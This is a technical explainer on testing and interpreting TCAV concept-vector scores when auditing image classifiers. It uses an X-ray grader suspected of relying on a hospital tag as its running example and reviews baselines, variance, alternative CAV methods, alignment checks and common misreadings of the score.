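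Suppose that 500 runs for the tag give an average score of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Against a fixed 0.5, the standard error is $0.05/\sqrt{500} = 0.0022$ and $t$ is about 4.5, which is highly significant. Now suppose that 500 random CAVs average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{500} + \frac{0.30^2}{500}} = 0.0136$$

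and $t$ is about 0.7, which is no evidence of an effect. The same scores pass one test and fail the other, so a report of a "significant" TCAV score should name the test behind it.

Both versions become more sensitive as the number of runs grows. If the tag's average were 0.55 in the second comparison, $t$ would be about 3.7 with 500 runs of each kind and 1.2 with 50. The p-value therefore depends partly on how many runs the auditor chooses, and it means little without the average score and its spread.

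Another way to get a baseline is to keep the images and shuffle their labels. The PyTorch Concepts documentation for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* describes such a test. Schrouff and colleagues use shuffled labels to check whether a layer encodes the concept. They resample the concept set 100 times and train ten CAVs on shuffled labels each time. They accept the real CAV if fewer than 5% of the shuffled ones classify new images as well as it does. The shuffled CAVs also provide a baseline for the sensitivities.

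An auditor who tests many concepts also needs to account for results that pass by chance. Ten concepts at five layers make 50 tests, and even if none of the concepts had any effect, two or three tests would still pass at $p < 0.05$ on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/50 = 0.001$. Kim and colleagues divided their threshold by 2, while Schrouff and colleagues corrected for every layer and concept they tested, which is a better model for an audit.

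#### What a small p-value leaves open

All 500 runs share the same concept images. If every tagged film in the set shows a patient lying down, every CAV may partly represent lying down, and the scores will be as consistent as if the CAVs represented the tag alone. The test measures only the variation that comes from randomly choosing counterexamples. *ICON decomposition* reports that small changes to a concept's own examples can shift the scores substantially. Repeating the analysis with a separately collected concept set would check for this sensitivity better than another 500 runs with the same set. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* likewise recommends using several concept sets and several layers.

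A concept can also get a significant score when the model does not use it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where the bars were red or green. Colour was independent of orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. Yet "colour" had a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers. Its effect was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third, and its sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation. The layers still encoded colour, so the concept classifier could find a direction for it, and because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, weak ones counted as much as strong ones.

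### How the score varies with the random images

CAVs for the same concept can differ a great deal from run to run. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs on ResNet50 with 60 concept images and 30 different sets of 60 random images. They compared the resulting CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.40, or an angle of about 66 degrees. Two random directions in such a large space would be much less alike, with a similarity of almost zero.

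Using more random images makes the CAV vary less. Wenkmann and Garreau define the CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries. They prove, for logistic regression and under mild assumptions, that this variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is now the number of random images. Their experiments, with $N$ between 10 and 300, showed the same pattern for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. The variance of a single input's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

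In many of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, however many random images they added. They attribute this mainly to borderline inputs, whose true sensitivity is close to zero. If 20 of 100 severe films have a true sensitivity of exactly zero and similar gradients, each new CAV gives all 20 slightly positive values or all 20 slightly negative ones, so the score might jump between 0.6 and 0.8. A more precise CAV makes those values smaller but doesn't make their sign more predictable.

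Averaging the scores of $s$ independent runs gives a score with $1/s$ of the variance of a single run. Wenkmann and Garreau would therefore recommend that someone with 2,000 random images do, say, 20 runs with 100 images each rather than one run with all 2,000. For anyone who needs the CAV direction itself, for instance to correct a model, they recommend a single run with as many images as possible, since the CAV then varies least.

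Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question the practice of splitting images between runs, because each CAV then comes from fewer images and is noisier. They would rather train one CAV on everything and change the score, replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\bigl(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x)\bigr)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises, and as $\alpha$ grows, the formula approaches the ordinary TCAV score. With $\alpha = 5$, the five films in the earlier example count as 0.999, 1.000, 0.159, 0.977 and 0.136, which gives a score of 0.65, compared with the ordinary score of 0.6. Films C and E, whose sensitivities are weakly negative, now add slightly to the score instead of counting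 as 0.

Assuming that the CAV's errors are normally distributed, Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for $\alpha$. With the first, a single CAV gives the same average result as multiple runs, with no more variance. The second makes each film's contribution the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice applies to the ordinary score, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. An auditor who wants results comparable with published TCAV scores should still average several runs. The smooth score seems better designed, but it is new and doesn't correct for poorly chosen concept images.

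### Directions that need no classifier

The direction that best separates two sets of images isn't always the direction of the concept. Suppose that a layer has two activations, and that the tag raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the tag's true direction is (1, 0). The overall brightness of a film raises both activations equally. The best way to detect the tag is to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels out the brightness. A good classifier would therefore learn weights close to (1, −1), and its CAV would be about (0.71, −0.71), which is about 45 degrees away from the tag's direction.

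This error also affects the TCAV score. If a film's "severe" logit depends only on the second activation, its gradient might be (0, 1). The tag has no effect on that activation, so the sensitivity should be 0, but the classifier's CAV gives −0.71. If the sensitivity were negative like this for every severe film, the TCAV score would be 0, and the auditor would conclude that the tag counts against "severe" when it has no influence.

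Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose the Pattern-CAV as a remedy. They turn the problem round: a linear classifier predicts the label from the activations, while their method predicts each activation from the label. The solution is

$$h_{\text{pat}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\,|X|} \sum_{(x,t) \in X} \bigl(f_l(x) - \bar{f}_l\bigr)\bigl(t - \bar{t}\bigr)$$

where $X$ is the whole concept set, counterexamples included. The label $t$ is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, $\bar{f}_l$ and $\bar{t}$ are averages over the set, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. Each entry of $h_{\text{pat}}$ is thus the covariance between one activation and the label, divided by the label's variance. With only two labels, the vector points from the mean of the counterexamples to the mean of the concept images. In the example above, if both sets are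 equally bright on average, the means differ only in the first activation and the direction comes out as (1, 0).

To test the effect on TCAV, Pahde and colleagues generated pictures of ten classes of bird. A single part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class, and the other parts were random. A network had to rely on the defining part, so that part's score should be far from 0.5. For two of the three networks in the main comparison, the Pattern-CAV gave the most extreme scores possible, while the classifiers' CAVs gave less extreme ones. For the third, ResNet18, all the methods did equally well.

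The Pattern-CAV is worse than an SVM at detecting whether an image contains the concept, so a classifier is the better choice when detection is the goal. The Pattern-CAV also can't separate concepts that occur together. If the tagged films were brighter on average than the untagged ones, the difference between the means would include brightness.

FastCAV, by Schmalwasser and colleagues, starts from the mean of all the images, with and without the concept, and points to the mean of the concept images. If $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$ are the means of the two sets, and $n_C$ and $n_N$ their sizes, the direction before scaling to unit length is

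$$\mu_C - \frac{n_C\mu_C + n_N\mu_N}{n_C + n_N} = \frac{n_N}{n_C + n_N}\,(\mu_C - \mu_N)$$

When there are two labels, the FastCAV vector is a multiple of the difference between the means, so it has the same direction as the Pattern-CAV. Aslam and colleagues use the Pattern-CAV formula under the name SignalCAV, and other papers call it the "difference of means". Agreement among these methods is therefore not independent confirmation.

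FastCAV's main advantage is its speed, which was 46.4 times that of an SVM on average and up to 63.6 times. Computing one CAV for ResNet50 took 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 135.4 for the SVM. At that rate, 500 runs for one concept at one layer would take about nine minutes instead of almost 19 hours. FastCAV was about as accurate as the SVM at telling concept images from random ones (0.89 against 0.87). Its CAVs also varied much less between random sets, with an average similarity of 0.82 against the SVM's 0.40. On a network for chest X-rays, the similarities were 0.79 and 0.46.

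Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two methods would find the same direction under strong assumptions. Both sets must follow normal distributions that spread equally in all directions, and the layer must have far more activations than there are images. In practice, the two methods' CAVs had a similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged".

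Aslam and colleagues go further and attribute the usual variability of TCAV scores to the choice of classifier. Replacing the SVM did reduce the spread considerably in their tests. But Wenkmann and Garreau also tested the difference of means, and the variance of the score still levelled off in most of their settings. There is little reason to prefer an SVM for TCAV, since getting a steadier direction is useful and takes little compute, but a steadier direction does not resolve the borderline films.

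### Concepts that are not a single direction

All of these methods assume that a concept lies in one direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how this assumption can fail. A network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras has to separate the four classes in its later layers, but it doesn't have to put the two striped animals on the same side. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The network may still encode stripes well, in two separate clusters.

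Their alternative is a concept activation region, a part of the activation space where the concept is mostly present. It can have a curved boundary and consist of several pieces. To find it, they use a kernel $\kappa(h, h')$, a function that is larger the closer two activation vectors $h$ and $h'$ are to each other. The concept density at a point $h$ is the average closeness to the concept images minus the average closeness to the counterexamples:

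$$\rho_C(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in P_C} \kappa\bigl(h, f_l(x)\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in N} \kappa\bigl(h, f_l(x)\bigr)$$

with $n$ images in each set. A positive density means that the concept images dominate nearby. For the region itself they train a support vector machine with the same kernel, which does a similar job without comparing each new point with every example. In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 images or recordings in each set, these curved boundaries classified new examples more accurately than flat ones, especially in later layers.

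Conceptual sensitivity has no obvious definition without a single concept vector, so Crabbé and van der Schaar define a different class score, TCAR, which is the fraction of the class's inputs whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They compared TCAR and TCAV with the proportion of each class that shows the concept, according to human annotators. The correlations for TCAR were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

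This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV is not designed to estimate how common a concept is. The TCAR score does not depend on the part of the network after the chosen layer, so if 90% of severe films have the hospital tag and the layer encodes it well, the score will be about 0.9 even if the tag has no effect on the grade. An auditor can use the region to check whether a flat boundary has missed a concept, but still needs a measure of influence, such as sensitivity, to tell whether the model relies on it.

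## Checking that the direction stands for the concept

An auditor can apply TCAV correctly and still get a score for the wrong concept. If the tagged films all show patients lying down, as in the earlier example, the "hospital tag" score partly measures how posture affects the grade.

Concept alignment is the degree to which a CAV represents the intended concept rather than something that merely occurs with it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, describe two ways alignment fails. The layer may not encode the concept along any direction, in which case the CAV's classifier does badly on new images and the auditor notices. Or the classifier may learn something that accompanies the concept. It can still do well on new images, because the same thing accompanies the concept there.

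### Directions trained without the concept

To find out how accurate a misaligned CAV can be, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained CAVs on images that never showed the concept. They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, a collection of images with labelled objects. They used the following procedure for "horse".

1. Train an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
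2. Run it on more images without horses, and keep those that it wrongly labels "horse" until there are 50.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses. None of its training images contains a horse.
4. Test both classifiers on the same new images, 100 with a horse and 100 without.

Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the classifiers trained on false positives averaged 74%, against 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (an angle of about 52 degrees). By comparison, the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

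This experiment shows that a direction can be nearly as accurate as a CAV without any examples of the concept. High accuracy therefore shows only that the direction predicts the concept in images like those in the test, though many papers report it as evidence of a CAV's quality.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary CAVs consist mostly of background. The first classifier picked the false positives, so the second partly reproduces it, and the two would be somewhat similar for that reason alone. Some false positives also resemble the concept itself. Those for "car" pointed to roads and buildings, but those for "dog" pointed to features of living animals, which dogs also have. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count any feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being necessary for it, so their definition includes both fur and roads.

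They also tried removing the part that the ordinary CAV shares with the CAV from false positives. If $v$ is the ordinary CAV and $v_{\text{fp}}$ the one from false positives, both of length 1, the corrected direction is $v - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v)\,v_{\text{fp}}$. This correction made roads and vegetation much less prominent in synthetic images generated to match the CAV for "car". They suggest it for future work, and training on more hard counterexamples might have the same effect.

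### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to use alongside accuracy. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they have replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. A classifier that recognises horses by their pasture should fail on these images.

The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. In a layer with $C$ grids of $H \times W$ activations, the evidence at row $h$ and column $w$ is

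$$\phi_{hw} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{chw}\, z_{chw}$$

where $z$ holds the activations, $v$ the CAV's weights and $b$ the classifier's constant. The values of $\phi$ add up to the classifier's output, $v \cdot z + b$. The score is the share of the positive values that falls inside the object's outline.

The table gives results from separate runs, again with 50 images in each set. It includes standard CAVs and Pattern-CAVs, as well as CAVs trained to match the outlines of the objects and "pooled" versions that give a feature the same weight everywhere in the image.

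| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Outline-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Standard classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

With new backgrounds, the standard CAVs fell almost to chance. The artificial images may have caused some of that drop, since they could disrupt the network as well as the CAV, and even the best CAVs reached only 0.607. But all the methods were tested on the same images, and the outline-trained CAVs lost about 4 points while the standard ones lost 28. Pooling is the easier improvement for an auditor because it doesn't require drawing outlines, and it raised all three numbers for the standard classifier.

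The Pattern-CAV had the lowest hard accuracy, so a direction that is steady from run to run isn't necessarily well aligned. The Pattern-CAV also improved little with more examples. If 99 of 100 concept images share a spurious feature, the one exception barely moves their mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit the exception.

The remaining measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether the CAV ignores changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image or replacing its background. If $\Delta z_i$ is the resulting change in the activations of image $i$, the robustness over $N$ images is

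$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}$$

The standard CAVs scored 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a random direction would score about 0.997, because it is nearly at right angles to any given change. The measure is therefore useful for comparing CAVs, but a high score means little on its own.

Misaligned CAVs can still carry information about the concept. ResNet50 distinguishes well over 100 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so a "dog" direction should raise the outputs for those classes more than for others. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a step along this direction raised the breeds' outputs about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. This held for every type of CAV they tried, although in several late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out. An auditor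 can run the same kind of test with any concept that is certain to affect some class.

### Concepts that occur together

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three properties of CAVs that can make TCAV scores misleading: entanglement between concepts, dependence on position in the image, and inconsistency across layers. A CAV for one concept is entangled with another concept if it also separates images with the second concept from images without it. They test for entanglement by training several CAVs for each concept and computing the average cosine similarity between the CAVs of every pair of concepts.

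They tried this on Elements, a set of synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes that they built for such tests. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape were independent, a second on images in which only triangles could be red, and a third on images in which all triangles, and only triangles, were red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as each was to itself across runs.

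Even the small similarity affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high scores only for "stripes" and "triangle", as it should. In the second network, "red" scored high too. That network had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it was unlikely to be using colour. This is plausible but not certain, because anything red in this dataset was a triangle, and the network could have used colour as an extra cue without making a mistake. Testing the network on images of red striped squares would help settle the question.

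Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's CAVs. Each element in these images has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities. The "red" direction therefore also represented "not blue" and "not green".

The correlation that misleads a CAV can come from the audit's own images, even if it was absent from the model's training data. *ICON decomposition* trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact, then audited it with nine sets of images, adding the artefact to some of the melanomas in each. The correlation between the artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets. Although the model could not have learned to rely on the artefact, a linear classifier's score for it rose with the correlation, and two scores based on CAVs stayed high.

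Their own method splits the variation in a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the class, and gives any shared part to the strongest contributor. It assigned the artefact less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. The method needs images labelled for every concept, and it can't account for a co-occurring concept that nobody has listed. A simpler precaution is to balance the concept set so that melanomas are equally common among images with and without the artefact.

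Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used two small language models to test how strongly two concepts can be correlated before they become inseparable. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often the concepts occurred together, such as positive sentiment with science. Linear classifiers identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and worse beyond it. If each concept is present in half of the examples, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the examples have both or neither. Two concepts that always occur together can't be told apart without further assumptions, but in theory a couple of exceptions are enough to separate them.

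The threshold of 0.5 comes from four simple concepts in text and may not carry over to X-rays. Mueller and colleagues also found that concepts can be distinguishable in the activations without having separate effects on the output. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without labels. Most of the features responded to only one concept, but changing the feature that best matched one concept often changed other concepts too.

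One proposed remedy is to train the CAVs of all the concepts together and penalise any similarity between them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this with 40 labelled attributes of celebrity portraits, in which beards and neckties often go together. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert VV^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

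where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ is the ordinary error of the Pattern-CAVs and each row of $V$ is one CAV. The matrix $VV^\top$ then lists the similarities between all the CAVs, and the penalty is zero when every pair is at right angles. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The CAVs ended up almost exactly at right angles to each other, and on average they detected their concepts nearly as well as before. Detection improved most for "pale skin" but got worse for some concepts, such as "young". A very large $\alpha$ ruined detection, because the directions became orthogonal but no longer represented any concept.

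In a test with planted concepts, the researchers added a timestamp to some portraits, then added a white box to half of those and to 10% of the rest. A map of the ordinary "timestamp" CAV also highlighted the box, whereas a map of the separated CAV concentrated on the timestamp. Making CAVs perpendicular is a reasonable aim for planted concepts like these, but it may not be for a beard and a moustache, since there could be good reason for the network to represent the two similarly.

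### Position in the image

A convolutional layer's activations depend on where things are in the image, so a CAV can end up representing a concept in only one place. If every tag in the concept set is in the top left corner, the CAV may represent "tag in the top left corner" and miss the effect of tags elsewhere.

The test that Nicolson and colleagues propose is to reshape the CAV into the layer's grid and compute its length at each position:

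$$S_{hw} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{chw}^2}$$

Positions with values near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score. When the researchers used only images with the concept on the left, the large values were on the left too. Images in which the concept had no preferred position gave an even map, at least on average over several runs.

They also used this property to study a network they had trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". They made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. The left-hand CAVs had high scores for the class, while the right-hand ones often scored no differently from random CAVs. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, as the class required.

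In skin images, the CAV for "dark borders" had its largest values along the top edge, which suggested that it would poorly represent dark borders elsewhere. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAV more accurate, but its values remained almost as uneven across positions. Pooling removes the dependence on position more thoroughly, but it would be a poor choice for a concept such as "dark corners", where position is part of the meaning.

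### Disagreement between layers

Two CAVs for the same concept in different layers are consistent if a step along the first has the same effect on the network as a step along the second. If $f$ is the part of the network between the layers, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are an input's activations in them, this requires

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

for every input. An ordinary non-linear step already breaks the rule. Suppose the network applies $f(a) = \max(0, a)$ to a single activation. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves it at 0. No single $v_2$ matches both.

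Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, consistent CAVs exist only if $f$ consists of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly along $v_1$, a condition that a real network is unlikely to satisfy. They also measured the gap between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in ResNet50. The gap was smaller than for random directions, so the layers' CAVs had something in common, but it remained even when the researchers searched directly for the best $v_2$. They suspect that each layer's CAV represents a different component of the concept.

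TCAV scores can therefore contradict each other between layers. In a network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although the concept classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues took the fraction $p$ of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, and defined the layer consistency score as $|2(p - 0.5)|$. With four layers, the score is 1 if all agree, 0.5 if one disagrees, and 0 if they split evenly.

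The average score was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of 6 classes and 16 concepts in ResNet50. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases respectively. But 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, which is too many for an auditor to trust a single layer.

A CAV's accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between layers. In the skin-cancer model, "ruler" appeared to raise the prediction of malignancy in one layer and lower it in a later one, though the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than 1%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that late layers tend to give the most accurate classifiers but may give worse alignment.

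### The choice of example images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to compute two sets of CAVs for the same 32 concepts in the same network, a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Each set detected its concepts well within its own collection, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1. For "rock" it was −0.02, despite AUCs of 0.93 and 0.83.

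A low similarity doesn't prove that the resulting TCAV scores would differ. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similarity of 0.40 between SVM runs with the same concept images, though in another network. But the similarity here is well below that, so random variation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the collections' contents explain it. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

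They found similar differences with a simpler method that explains each class as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. For "hockey arena", the leading concepts were "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. They recommend taking the example images from a source similar to the model's training data. For the X-ray grader, that means using films from the two hospitals rather than pictures of tags from the internet.

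The choice of counterexamples, as well as the examples, affects how accurate a CAV is. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and made CAVs for features dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random skin images as counterexamples, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

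The more accurate CAVs had a different fault. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two concepts have opposite meanings. Both CAVs had the same counterexample images, so both presumably pointed partly towards the presence of any vascular structure.

Many of the TCAV scores for these medical concepts were nevertheless consistent across layers, whichever set of counterexamples was used. They also looked plausible, since the irregular features had high scores for malignancy. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores. An auditor who had checked only for consistency across layers and plausibility would have accepted the scores.

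### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" naturally suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the room, which would be odd if toilets were harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how easy the two are to recognise using normalised average precision. This score is high when a classifier ranks the images that show something above those that don't, and they adjusted it so that rare and common labels are comparable.

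The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers often explain with them. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than each of the five leading concepts in one explanation of it: "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%).

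The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the scene network learned the classes through full training, whereas the researchers tested the concepts with a linear classifier on the features of an existing network. A network might also combine several cues that it detects only weakly. Their recommendation to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class therefore seems too strict as a general rule. But if the layer barely encodes a concept, the concept's CAV can't be trusted, and if the concept is also much harder to recognise than the class, the CAV may represent the class instead.

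### Five checks before reading the score

An auditor can run the following checks, starting with the quickest and ending with those that need more CAVs. If a check fails, the auditor usually needs to change the concept set or the layer before interpreting the TCAV score.

1. **Sort held-out images by the CAV.** Compute $v \cdot f_l(x)$ for images that played no part in training, and look at the top, the middle and the bottom of the ranking. The check fails if the top images share something other than the concept. The standard CAV for "car" put street scenes with roads and buildings at the top. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that sorting gives a good overview but often misses subtler companions, so it helps to map the evidence $\phi$ as well. Such maps revealed that "building" CAVs often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect the sky. For the hospital tag, a map that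 highlights the patient's shoulders is a failure.

2. **Test on hard negatives.** These are images that lack the concept but have its usual companions, such as new films from hospital A with the tag painted out. The auditor should also test the reverse, by pasting tags into films from hospital B. The check fails if the painted-out films still count as tagged or if accuracy falls towards 50%. If the original counterexamples were also painted-out films, the classifier may have learned to detect the retouching. Retouching a different corner of some tagged films would expose this, because the CAV would then treat them as untagged.

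3. **Swap the concept set.** Collect a second set from another source or period, train a new CAV, and test each CAV on the other's images. The check fails if both are accurate on their own images but near chance on the other's, or if the TCAV score moves from one side of the random baseline to the other. Low similarity between the two CAVs is a weaker warning, and the similarity between repeated runs with one set is the right yardstick for it.

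4. **Compare layers.** Compute the TCAV score in several layers chosen in advance. The check fails if some scores are significantly above the random baseline and others significantly below it. In that case the auditor can report the score for each layer but can't say whether the concept generally counts for or against the class. The melanoma example shows that agreement between layers isn't enough to pass a CAV.

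5. **Measure similarity to the CAVs of related concepts.** For the tag, these might include "lying down" and "portable scanner". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept vectors, uses the highest similarity between a concept's CAV and that of any other concept in the dataset. The check fails if the tag's CAV is about as close to "portable scanner" as it is to itself across runs, or if concepts with opposite meanings are each other's nearest neighbours. A moderate similarity may reflect a real relationship, as between "sky" and "blue". A low one proves little in so large a layer, and it says nothing about companions that the auditor didn't think to include.

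## Reading the score without overstating it

Suppose the CAV for the hospital tag passes all five checks, and the tag's TCAV score for the class "severe" is 0.9. The auditor can write that, for 90% of severe films, a small step along the tag direction in the CAV's layer would raise the "severe" logit. Writing that the tag decided 90% of the grades, or even that the model relies heavily on the tag, would overstate the result.

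### High, low and middling scores

A score near 1 means that the concept pushes towards the class for almost every input, but the push may still be too weak to change any prediction.

A score near 0 may mean that the concept counts against the class for almost every input, or that it has no effect at all. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the formula counts only sensitivities above zero, so the score doesn't distinguish zero sensitivities from negative ones. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) defines a similar score that counts zeros as positive. A concept with no effect would get the highest possible score under that rule and the lowest under the usual one, so an auditor should count exact zeros separately.

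Wenkmann and Garreau read a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect, which does not rule out an effect. The sensitivities may all be close to zero, with signs that are mostly noise. But the concept may also count strongly for the class in half of the inputs and strongly against it in the other half, so colour can score near 0.5 even in a model that relies on it. If the score is an average over several CAVs, some may have scored almost 1 and others almost 0. A histogram of the sensitivities for each CAV would tell these cases apart.

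A non-significant result means only that the concept's scores did not differ reliably from the comparison value. The model may still use the concept, and the test may have missed it because the auditor did too few runs or the CAVs varied too much. To argue that the model ignores the tag, the auditor needs a layer that encodes the tag well, consistently tiny sensitivities, and ideally a test that changes the tag in the films themselves.

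A significant result can also mean little. Pfau and colleagues tested pairs that seemed unrelated, such as textures with the class "great white shark" and colours with "apron". TCAV's t-test found these pairs significant in every layer they tried. None were significant after correction for multiple tests when they used their own sensitivity measure and a comparison against CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The network may use colour to recognise aprons, but a test that finds every concept significant is of little use for screening.

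### Signs without sizes

Suppose that a class contains ten films. Nine have a sensitivity of +0.01 and the tenth has a sensitivity of −2. Nine out of ten are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.9. The mean sensitivity is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.01 - 2}{10} = -0.191$$

The score suggests that the concept favours the class, while the mean suggests the opposite. The ten individual values show that the concept hardly matters for nine films and matters a great deal for one, which neither summary reveals.

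Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could also account for the size of the sensitivities. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates how much concepts affect the output of language models, uses the raw sensitivities to do this. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "grass" and "dimples", which could have identical TCAV scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the prediction.

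Schrouff and colleagues examined the class "basketball" in EfficientNet-B3, an image classifier. The ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had TCAV scores of 1, while perceived race scored 0.91 and perceived gender 0.85. On a measure that includes the size of each concept's effect, the ball came first and the hoop second, while race and gender were indistinguishable from CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The TCAV score of 0.91 therefore doesn't show that perceived race mattered almost as much as the ball.

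The researchers caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased. Another reason for caution is that their classifier for race performed much worse (75%) than those for the game concepts (about 99%), and an inaccurate CAV tends to make the size-based measure smaller.

The size of a sensitivity has to be compared with something, since one unit of distance along the CAV may be a large change in one layer and a trivial one in another. One comparison is with the typical sensitivity to random CAVs in the same layer. Another is with how far adding the concept moves the activations along the CAV. If adding a tag to a film moves its activations 3 units along the CAV, a sensitivity of 0.4 corresponds to a rise of roughly 1.2 in the logit, provided the slope stays about the same over that distance.

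### When only linear steps remain

Near the output, the score can lose even its information about how many inputs the concept favours. One CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1 at the layer just before the output, and the same is true of any other layer with only linear steps above it. In many image networks, the last convolutional layer is one of these, because the network only averages its activations over the positions in the image and then takes a weighted sum. If the matrix $P$ does the averaging, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$, the logit is

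$$h_{l,k}(a) = w_k \cdot (Pa) + b_k = (P^\top w_k) \cdot a + b_k$$

The gradient $P^\top w_k$ does not depend on the activations $a$, so here too every input has the same sensitivity to a given CAV. The score is 1 if that sensitivity is positive and 0 if it is negative or zero, although a concept with zero sensitivity has no effect.

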